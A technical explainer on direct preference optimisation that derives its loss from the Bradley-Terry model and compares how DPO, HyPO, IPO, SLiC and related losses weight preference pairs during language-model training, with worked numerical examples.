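# Direct preference optimisation: the Bradley-Terry gradient and how its variants weight training pairs

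## Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a rater preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had mostly used until then to fit language models to human preferences.

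DPO is now a standard tool. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it, though reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in the comparisons the book surveys. Many variants keep DPO's structure but change how much each pair counts during training. To understand these changes, one needs the original loss, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons.

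### Preference data

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, in symbols π(y|x). Such products are tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. A log-probability of −100 is nothing unusual for a response of a hundred tokens or more. (All logarithms here are natural.)

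DPO uses two versions of the model. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually already fine-tuned on example answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for "winner" and "loser".

In the standard procedure, developers sample both responses from the reference model and ask people to pick the one they prefer. In practice, developers often reuse existing preference data. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label marking the preferred one. They did not have access to the model that wrote the responses, so they fine-tuned another model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference.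 This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the data.

Human raters have since become less common. According to Lambert, most popular preference datasets now use a strong language model as the rater. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

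### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula for chess in the late 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each item i has a positive "worth" w_i, and the chance that it beats item j is its share of their combined worth:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

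It is usually more convenient to work with a score s_i = log w_i, which can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_i gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. For language models the items are responses to a prompt, and the score of a response is its reward, r(x, y). If two responses have rewards 1.5 and 0.5, raters pick the better one with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and the worse one 27% of the time. A reward difference of 3 raises the first figure to 95%.

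The Bradley-Terry model has only t−1 free parameters for t items, whereas an unrestricted model needs a separate probability for each of the t(t−1)/2 pairs (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). For four responses, that means three parameters instead of six. The model needs fewer because it assumes that odds multiply, a rule Hamilton and colleagues give as one of the oldest justifications of the model. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can therefore represent a population of raters that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

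The formula depends only on differences in score, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same choice probabilities as 1.5 and 0.5. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant added to the rewards can differ between prompts. Comparisons therefore determine a reward function only up to an arbitrary added function of the prompt, f(x). In most statistical work, analysts treat this ambiguity as a nuisance and remove it by a convention such as making the worths sum to one, but it is useful in the derivation of DPO.

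### From comparisons to a logistic loss

Nobody observes the rewards. Maximum likelihood estimates them by finding the values under which the recorded choices are most probable. The Bradley-Terry model gives one recorded choice the probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). For independent choices these probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and maximising the sum is the same as minimising its negative. With an average over the dataset D in place of the sum, the loss is

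L(r) = −E_D [ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

This is the loss of logistic regression, with the difference in reward as the input and "the rater preferred y_w" as the outcome. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 when the reward difference is 1, 0.69 when it is 0, and 1.31 when it is −1, meaning that the rewards put the pair in the wrong order. If 100 raters compare the same two responses and 73 pick the first, the total loss is smallest at a difference of log(73/27) = 0.99, close to the true difference of 1 in the example above.

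In RLHF this loss trains a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Hamilton and colleagues cite Lester Ford's condition that the estimated scores are finite only if, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A typical preference dataset has one label per pair, so the chosen response has won every comparison it took part in. If each response had its own free score, the best-fitting difference between the two scores would be infinite. The network's shared parameters tie the scores of different responses together, which reduces the tendency for differences to grow without limit but doesn't remove it. IPO, one of the first variants of DPO, addresses the tendency that remains.

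### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward without moving far from the reference model. For a reward function r the objective is

maximise over π: E_{x∼D, y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The positive constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to produce text on which the reward model is unreliable, or only a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

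Both terms are averages over responses sampled from π, so they merge into one average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise over π: E_{x∼D, y∼π} [ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

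The partition function Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of the definition gives r(x, y)/β = log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + log Z(x). With this in place of r(x, y)/β, the reference model drops out and the quantity to minimise, for each prompt, becomes

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x) ) − log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on π. The first is at least zero, and equals zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is π_r.

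A prompt with only three possible responses shows the effect. Take β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | β log(π_r/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.15 | −0.70 |

Response A has the highest reward, and its probability more than doubles. B's probability is only slightly lower than A's because the reference model gave B a high probability. With β = 0.1 the penalty is much weaker, and A's probability rises above 99.9%.

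For a real language model this formula does not yield a usable policy, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^469 different responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last column of the table contains the first term on the right. Each entry is the true reward minus 0.70, which is β log Z(x) for this prompt. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is exactly the kind of constant that Bradley-Terry comparisons cannot detect. In the difference between the rewards of two responses it cancels, and the probability that raters prefer y_w to y_l becomes

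P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log[π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Everything in this expression is easy to compute once one has the policy. The remaining step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r and fit it by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. Let ρ be the log-ratio difference:

ρ = log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

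The DPO loss is then

L_DPO(θ) = −E_D [ log σ(βρ) ]

The implicit reward of a response is β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The margin u = βρ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training moves these to −115 and −105. The chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 5, so ρ = 10. With β = 0.1, the margin is 1, the predicted chance of the observed preference is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

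RLHF fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that scores well under that model, drawing fresh samples from the policy throughout. DPO fits the policy to the pairs in a single stage of supervised training. One stage is enough because the policy defines an implicit reward and is already optimal for it.

The change of variables can represent every preference pattern that Bradley-Terry rewards can produce. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, for any β > 0 and any reference model that gives every response a positive probability, each family of rewards differing only by some f(x) contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one with Z(x) = 1. They also used the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry, to derive a version of the loss for rankings of more than two responses, but practitioners rarely use this version.

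### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires that raters' choices follow Bradley-Terry scores. Bradley usually found that the model fitted well in food technology and consumer testing. When it fitted poorly, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and raters judged by that characteristic whenever the item came up. Responses to an open-ended prompt can easily differ in this way, for example when one is a refusal.

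Pooling raters also hides disagreement between them. In a small example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The fitted worths give the second diet a 90% chance of beating the first with one judge and a 36% chance with the other. The pooled data give 63%, which describes neither judge. Preference datasets pool many raters in the same way, and a single reward function can represent only the aggregate.

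Human judgements of text show at least some sign of the predicted noise. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time where the two methods were close in quality and 87% of the time where one was clearly worse. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that agreement grows with the quality gap, but so do other models of choice. When a pair's label depends only on which model wrote each response, there is no rater noise for σ to describe. The loss can still be computed on such pairs, but interpreting it as a likelihood is harder to justify.

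A second assumption is that the policy class, the set of distributions the network can represent, includes every possible distribution. The step that identified π_r as the optimum minimised over all distributions, as if the policy were a table with a free entry for every prompt and response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries. They show that DPO still recovers the RLHF policy if some setting of the network's parameters gives the true reward as its implicit reward. Otherwise, the result can depend on how often each pair occurs in the data.

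The equivalence with RLHF also depends on having enough data. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods reach the same optimum when the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy can represent the optimal policy, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact. Their proof assumes that the pairs are sampled from the reference model, so in the limit every response this model can produce is compared with others. A dataset of responses written by other models does not guarantee this coverage.

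With finite data, DPO and reward modelling can differ in accuracy even when both can represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly k log(d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the difference is about a hundredfold, ignoring constants. The construction shows that such a gap can exist, but it does not establish how large the gap is on real preference data.

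Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for one more condition, that the optimal policy must give the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. The objective does not guarantee this. The formula for π_r implies that the optimal log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses equals the gap under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by β. In the numerical example above, the reference gap is −20. A true reward difference of 1 adds 1/0.1 = 10, so the optimal gap is −10, the same as the trained policy's. That policy fits the raters' preferences perfectly but still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. A difference in length alone can produce a gap of this size.

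Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives seems too strong. The substitution that leads to the DPO loss holds for any reference model with positive probabilities, and the RLHF optimum has the same negative gap, which they describe as the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. Their result does correct a common misreading of the loss, though. A large margin means that the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, but it can still be the less likely of the two.

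## The original DPO gradient and its sigmoid weight

Gradient descent trains the policy by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the loss gradient from the parameters θ. The gradient, written ∇, lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. Differentiating the DPO loss therefore shows what each preference pair contributes to training. Each pair's gradient is the difference between two ordinary language-model gradients, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the policy fits the pair better.

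### Differentiating the loss

The loss on one pair is ℓ = −log σ(u). Written out in full, the margin is

u = β [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) + log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The derivation uses two properties of the sigmoid: its derivative is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). By the chain rule,

∇ℓ = −[ σ′(u) / σ(u) ] ∇u

∇ℓ = −[ 1 − σ(u) ] ∇u

∇ℓ = −σ(−u) ∇u

The two reference log-probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of ∇u:

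∇u = β [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Putting this into the previous line gives the DPO gradient for one pair:

∇ℓ = −β σ(−u) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The gradient of the whole loss is the average of this expression over the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give the same formula in their main text, but their appendix reverses the sign of the margin, which would give the largest weights to the pairs that the policy already fits best. The error has no practical effect, because their code computes the loss correctly and the software automatically derives the gradient from it.

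### Scale, weight and direction

The bracket, d = ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x), sets the direction of the step. The first term is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response would follow, and it makes that response more likely. The subtracted term makes the rejected response less likely. A step with learning rate η adds ηβσ(−u)d to the parameters, which to a first approximation raises the pair's margin by ηβ²σ(−u)‖d‖². This quantity cannot be negative, so a small enough step on a single pair never lowers its margin, although it can lower the probability of the chosen response.

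The pair weight is g(u) = σ(−u). Under the implicit rewards, σ(u) is the probability of the recorded preference, so σ(−u) is the probability of the opposite one. A pair with a margin of 1 has a predicted probability of 0.73 and a weight of 0.27. Logistic regression also weights each example in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. The weight falls smoothly as the margin grows, most steeply at u = 0. It is close to e^(−u) for large positive margins and approaches 1 for large negative ones.

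The constant β appears twice, in front of the gradient and inside the weight. In front, it has little effect with the usual optimisers. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying all gradients by the same constant changes almost nothing. Inside the weight, β determines how far the policy can move from the reference model before a pair stops counting. The weight drops to 0.119 at a margin of 2, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference ρ of 4 when β = 0.5, 20 when β = 0.1 and 200 when β = 0.01. (Some variants choose a separate β for each pair.)

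With a small β, training thus keeps widening the margin between the two responses for longer. *GAW-PO* (2026) attributes the common choice of β ≈ 0.1 to the risk that more aggressive optimisation makes the policy collapse. In its experiments with seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002, all at the same learning rate, standard DPO needed the larger values, which regularise more strongly.

### Every pair starts with the same weight

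Every margin is 0 when training begins, so every pair has the weight σ(0) = 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation. The first step therefore gives no extra weight to pairs that are hard for the model.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the "reward estimate is wrong". The reward here is the implicit reward, not the raw likelihood. In the earlier numerical example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. That pair starts with a weight of 1/2, and so would a pair with the two numbers swapped.

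Once training has moved the first pair to −115 and −105, its weight at β = 0.1 is only 0.27, although the rejected response is still far more probable than the chosen one. If both responses reach −110, and so become equally likely, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.119, about a quarter of its initial value. If the second pair drifts from −100 and −120 to −105 and −115, its weight rises to 0.73, even though the policy still makes the chosen response far more probable than the rejected one.

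### Two tests for comparing weights

Many variants of DPO replace σ(−u) with another function of the margin. Two calculations make such functions comparable. The simpler one evaluates the weight at four test margins:

| Margin u | ρ at β = 0.1 | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −40 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
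| 6 | 60 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A margin of −4 means that the policy has moved strongly against the label, which can happen because the pair is hard or because the label is wrong. The weight is the same in both cases. It is about twice the weight of a new pair, 8 times that of a pair at margin 2 and 400 times that of a pair at margin 6. The weight cannot exceed 1, so no pair can count more than twice as much as it did at the start.

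The other test asks where training would settle if raters disagreed. Suppose that they prefer response A to response B with probability p, and let u be the margin of A over B. A share p of the labels record A as the chosen response, and each contributes a loss f(u). The remaining labels record B, for which the margin has the opposite sign, so each contributes f(−u). The expected loss is

p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u)

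At a minimum its derivative with respect to u is zero:

p f′(u) − (1 − p) f′(−u) = 0

The pair weight is minus the derivative of the loss, g(u) = −f′(u), so this condition becomes

p g(u) = (1 − p) g(−u)

On the left is the average upward push from raters who chose A, and on the right the average downward push from those who chose B. The margin at which they balance is the fitted margin. For DPO the equation reads p σ(−u) = (1 − p) σ(u). Because σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, its solution is

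u = ln( p / (1 − p) )

With p = 0.75, the fitted margin is ln 3 = 1.10. At this margin, a label that favours A has weight 0.25 and one that favours B has weight 0.75, so their expected contributions to the gradient cancel because 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75. The predicted probability σ(1.10) is 0.75, the true share of raters who prefer A, so DPO recovers the Bradley-Terry reward difference exactly. The DPO loss is convex in u, so it has no other stationary point. A weight function of a different shape generally gives a different fitted margin, and its margins can no longer be interpreted as log-odds in this way.

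If p = 1, as for a pair with a single label considered in isolation, no finite margin solves the equation. The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If the length of d is constant and the steps are tiny, the time needed to raise the margin from 0 to u is proportional to e^u + u − 1. A margin of 2 takes 8.4 units and a margin of 6 takes 408. With a constant weight of 1/2, they would take 4 and 12 units.

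### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the weight is essential, because an unweighted version of the method can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline they call "unlikelihood", which maximises

log π_θ(y_w|x) − α log π_θ(y_l|x)

for a coefficient α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, its gradient has the same direction as DPO's, with a constant in place of the weight. They included four values of α in an experiment in which a small model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On harder tasks the baseline failed. The two summaries of Reddit posts that they print consist almost entirely of the word "when", repeated over and over. They left the baseline out of their main comparisons for summarisation and dialogue, and attributed the failure to "unconstrained likelihood minimization".

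The mathematics makes this explanation plausible. The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the policy gives a token probability q, the derivative of log q with respect to that token's logit is 1 − q. The upward push on a token in a chosen response therefore fades as q approaches 1, while the downward push on a token in a rejected response gets stronger as q approaches 0. Since log q can fall without limit, the objective has no optimum. DPO pushes in the same direction, but its weight decays roughly as e^(−u) once the margin is large, which weakens the push on both responses.

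The baseline changes too much at once to isolate the effect of the weight. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so making the weight constant also removes the reference model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether training needs a weight that depends on a reference model or only one that falls as the pair improves. A coefficient α below 1 also changes the gradient's direction, because it shrinks the rejected response's contribution. Two printed samples show that the failure can occur, but not how often it does or whether a lower learning rate would have prevented it.

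A cleaner ablation exists for a different kind of model. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, trained language models to judge responses. The model writes some reasoning about a response and is then asked whether the response is good. The probability of the answer "Yes" plays the part of the worth in a Bradley-Terry comparison. Differentiating the resulting likelihood gives a weight of the same form as DPO's, equal to the model's probability for the opposite preference. Feng and colleagues removed only this weight from the training of a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and measured how often the model picked the preferred response in held-out pairs:

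| Test data | With the weight | Without the weight | Plain Bradley-Terry reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 70.5% | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Instruction following | 61.4% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 62.1% | 77.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Without the weight, the more elaborate method did worse than a plain reward model on all three datasets. Feng and colleagues attribute this to equal weights making the model overfit the pairs it already judges well and neglect the others. This comparison is stronger evidence than the "when" summaries because only the weight changed. However, it concerns models that score text, and their training does not use DPO's log-ratios to a reference model, so it supports weighting by prediction error in general more than DPO's particular weight.

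### Why misranked pairs often stay misranked

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that the weight rarely corrects the policy's wrong rankings, even though it favours badly fitted pairs. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy differs from the share of pairs with a positive margin because the margin also depends on the reference model.

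They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew. Yet at the point of lowest validation loss, after which the model starts to overfit, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting began.

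DPO changed ranking accuracy just as little in published models. On a set of pairs with human votes from the AlpacaFarm benchmark, the supervised version of Zephyr 7B ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly and the DPO version 42.1%. For Tülu 2 7B, the figures were 41.9% and 42.1%. These figures are probably below 50% partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every additional token lowers a response's probability. When Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the two DPO models reached 54% and 53%, still close to chance.

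Their explanation starts from the reference model's preference for the rejected response,

c = log[ π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ]

which is positive for a misranked pair. The margin can then be written as

u = β ( log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x) ] + c )

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm in this formula is at least 0, that is, when u ≥ βc. Since the loss falls as u rises, this is the same as requiring that

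ℓ ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and c = 20, as in the example of −120 and −100, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the ranking flips. With c = 60, it has to fall to 0.002. The pair weight at the flip is σ(−βc), which is 0.119 for c = 20 and 0.002 for c = 60, so a pair with a larger initial error has a smaller weight as it approaches the flip. By the rough calculation above, flipping the pair with c = 60 takes about 49 times as long as flipping the one with c = 20.

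Yang and colleagues also point to this weakening and conclude that policies can get trapped in a region where the loss has fallen but the ranking is still wrong. The weight is 1/2 at the start however large c is, and it shrinks only as the pair improves, so they go too far in suggesting that the gradient is small whenever the reference model is badly wrong. The weight also never reaches zero, so the policy is not strictly trapped. For a pair with a consistent label, the obstacle is training time, because developers usually make only one or a few passes through the data.

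When raters disagree on a pair, even the optimal DPO policy may give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If a fraction p of raters prefer the chosen response, the fitted margin is ln(p/(1−p)). If the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the optimal policy reverses that ranking only when the margin exceeds βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, more than 88% of raters must prefer the chosen response. If 75% do, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 3^10, or about 59,000, but the rejected response remains more likely.

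Chen and colleagues used an equivalent formula to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. For Zephyr and Tülu 2, the median over five values of β was 99%, compared with an actual accuracy of 42%. This gap probably overstates the failure of training. Each AlpacaFarm pair has only four votes, and when all four agreed, Chen and colleagues set the share of dissenting raters to 0.001. Four unanimous votes are weak evidence for so small a share. If 80% of raters preferred the chosen response, four raters would still all choose it 41% of the time, and the optimal policy would move much less from the reference model.

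DPO can fail to correct a ranking even when the weight stays high. In one of Chen and colleagues' hardest examples, a user who has been asking about VPN services says that they will check a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference log-ratio c is 457.6, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10^(−20) for the ranking to flip. Instead, the loss averaged 3.05 at the best checkpoint, far above its starting value of 0.69. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a margin of about −3, which means the policy had moved away from the label even though DPO was giving the pair a weight of about 0.95, close to the maximum.

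Pairs share parameters, which is how this can happen. In plain gradient descent on a batch of N pairs, the margin of pair i changes by approximately

Δu_i ≈ (ηβ²/N) Σ_j σ(−u_j) d_i·d_j

where d_i·d_j is the inner product of the two pairs' directions. A pair's own weight controls only the term with j = i. Wherever d_i·d_j is negative, a step that helps pair j lowers the margin of pair i. If most of the batch teaches the policy to prefer shorter answers, for instance, one heavily weighted pair that favours a long answer may lose out. The size of the initial error is not decisive either. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, about putting heavy objects inside a piano, c was only 0.26, but the average loss rose to 0.86.

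### Pushing harder on misranked pairs

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the early fall in the weight "premature satisfaction" and propose HyPO, a small change to DPO, to prevent it. HyPO is the same as DPO when the reference model ranks a pair correctly. Otherwise, it treats the reference model as neutral by setting c to 0. In their example, β = 1, c = 3 and the policy still makes the rejected response e times as likely as the chosen one. DPO gives this pair a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.119. With c = 0, the margin is −1 and the weight is 0.731, and the weight stays above 1/2 until the policy no longer favours the rejected response.

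The change affects a large part of the data. Yuan and colleagues computed reference log-ratios on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, and found that even a reference model that had already had preference training misranked roughly 45% of the pairs. When they trained the same Llama 3 8B model with each method, the final policy ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly under DPO and 60.4% under HyPO.

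HyPO also scored 8.9 percentage points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges responses against those of GPT-4. This figure averages length-controlled and raw win rates for two Llama 3 models. Part of the gain came from using a stronger reference model and adding a constant that raises the required margin. Without these additions the gain was 4.7 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of changing c.

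HyPO corrects the ranking, but when raters disagree about a pair, its result is no longer the optimum of the RLHF objective, whose KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model. HyPO ignores the reference model for labels that contradict it and is the same as DPO for labels that agree with it. If β = 0.1 and c = 20 again, and 75% of raters prefer the response that is less likely under the reference model, HyPO's upward and downward pushes balance when that response's log-probability is about 7.8 above the other's. Under DPO, they balance when it is 9.0 below.

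Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better answers. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through training and had GPT-4 compare 500 of its responses with those of the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy and the loss on test data were still improving. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pre-training. They also tried multiplying c by a constant between 0 and 2 for all pairs, and found that accuracy and win rate moved together only when the influence of the reference model was strong.

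HyPO weakens that influence only on misranked pairs, which may be why Yuan and colleagues saw both measures improve, but the two studies also used different models and data. Yuan and colleagues note that their change could do harm when a label is wrong and the reference model rightly disagrees with it. DPO's weight then falls early, which limits the damage, whereas HyPO keeps pushing hard towards the wrong answer.

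## IPO and SLiC: linear and on-off weights

HyPO keeps DPO's sigmoid weight and changes the margin that goes into it. Other variants keep the margin u = βρ and replace the loss. If the loss on a pair is some function f(u) instead of −log σ(u), the chain rule gives

∇ℓ = f′(u) ∇u = −β g(u) d, with g(u) = −f′(u)

The direction d is the same as in DPO, so the choice of f changes only the pair weight. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this family GPO in *Generalized Preference Optimization* and treat each preference pair as a binary classification problem, in which the sign of u is the model's prediction of which response the rater preferred. Statisticians have studied losses for such problems for decades. Three of the six losses in the table match published preference-training methods, and the other three had no counterpart when Tang and colleagues wrote.

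| Loss | f(u) | Weight g(u) | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Fitted margin, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | σ(−u) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2(1 − u) | 10 | 2 | −2 | −10 | 0.50 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 if u < 1, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | e^(−u) | 54.6 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
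| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − u)² | 2 max(0, 1 − u) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 2σ(u)σ(−u)² | 0.035 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.00001 | 1.10 |

The weights can be compared within a row but not between rows, because multiplying a whole loss by a constant changes little under the usual optimisers. The Savage loss is unusual because its weight falls again for badly misranked pairs. Tang and colleagues list it as convex, but it is not, because the weight of a convex loss never falls as a pair becomes more badly misranked.

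Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, so that a new pair has a positive weight. If f is also convex and differentiable, the fitted margin has the right sign. The slope of the expected loss at u = 0 is (2p − 1)f′(0), which is negative when p is above one half, so the minimum lies to the right of 0. They also prove that the policy with the lowest GPO loss is the optimal RLHF policy for the reward function that minimises the same f. That reward function is the Bradley-Terry one only for some choices of f, such as the logistic loss.

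### When every rater agrees

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) began with an objection to DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair of responses where every rater prefers the same one. The Bradley-Terry model can match such data only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response probability 0, however large the KL penalty's coefficient β is.

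Pairs with a single label always look unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected by this because its reward model underfits in practice. The reward differences stay finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Azar and colleagues' main illustration has no prompt and only three responses, a, b and c. The policy is a table with one logit θ for each response, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The margin of a over b is then β(θ_a − θ_b), and the other margins have the same form. The data contain three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. When θ_a > θ_b > θ_c, doubling the gaps between the logits doubles all three margins and lowers the DPO loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the probability of a tends to 1 as the gaps grow. In runs of 18,000 steps, DPO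 converged to a at every strength of regularisation they tried.

A response that never wins has the opposite problem, because DPO drives its probability to 0. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common case in real data, where many responses appear only once. (The dataset they print for this experiment cannot show the effect, since it contains no comparison with the losing response. They presumably trained on a different one.)

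The objection concerns the minimum of the loss, but training normally stops long before that, and until then β still matters. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, raising ρ to 20 takes about a hundred times as long with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1. The three-response example exaggerates the danger because it repeats the same comparisons thousands of times. It also uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients much as RMSprop does and so partly offsets the shrinking weight.

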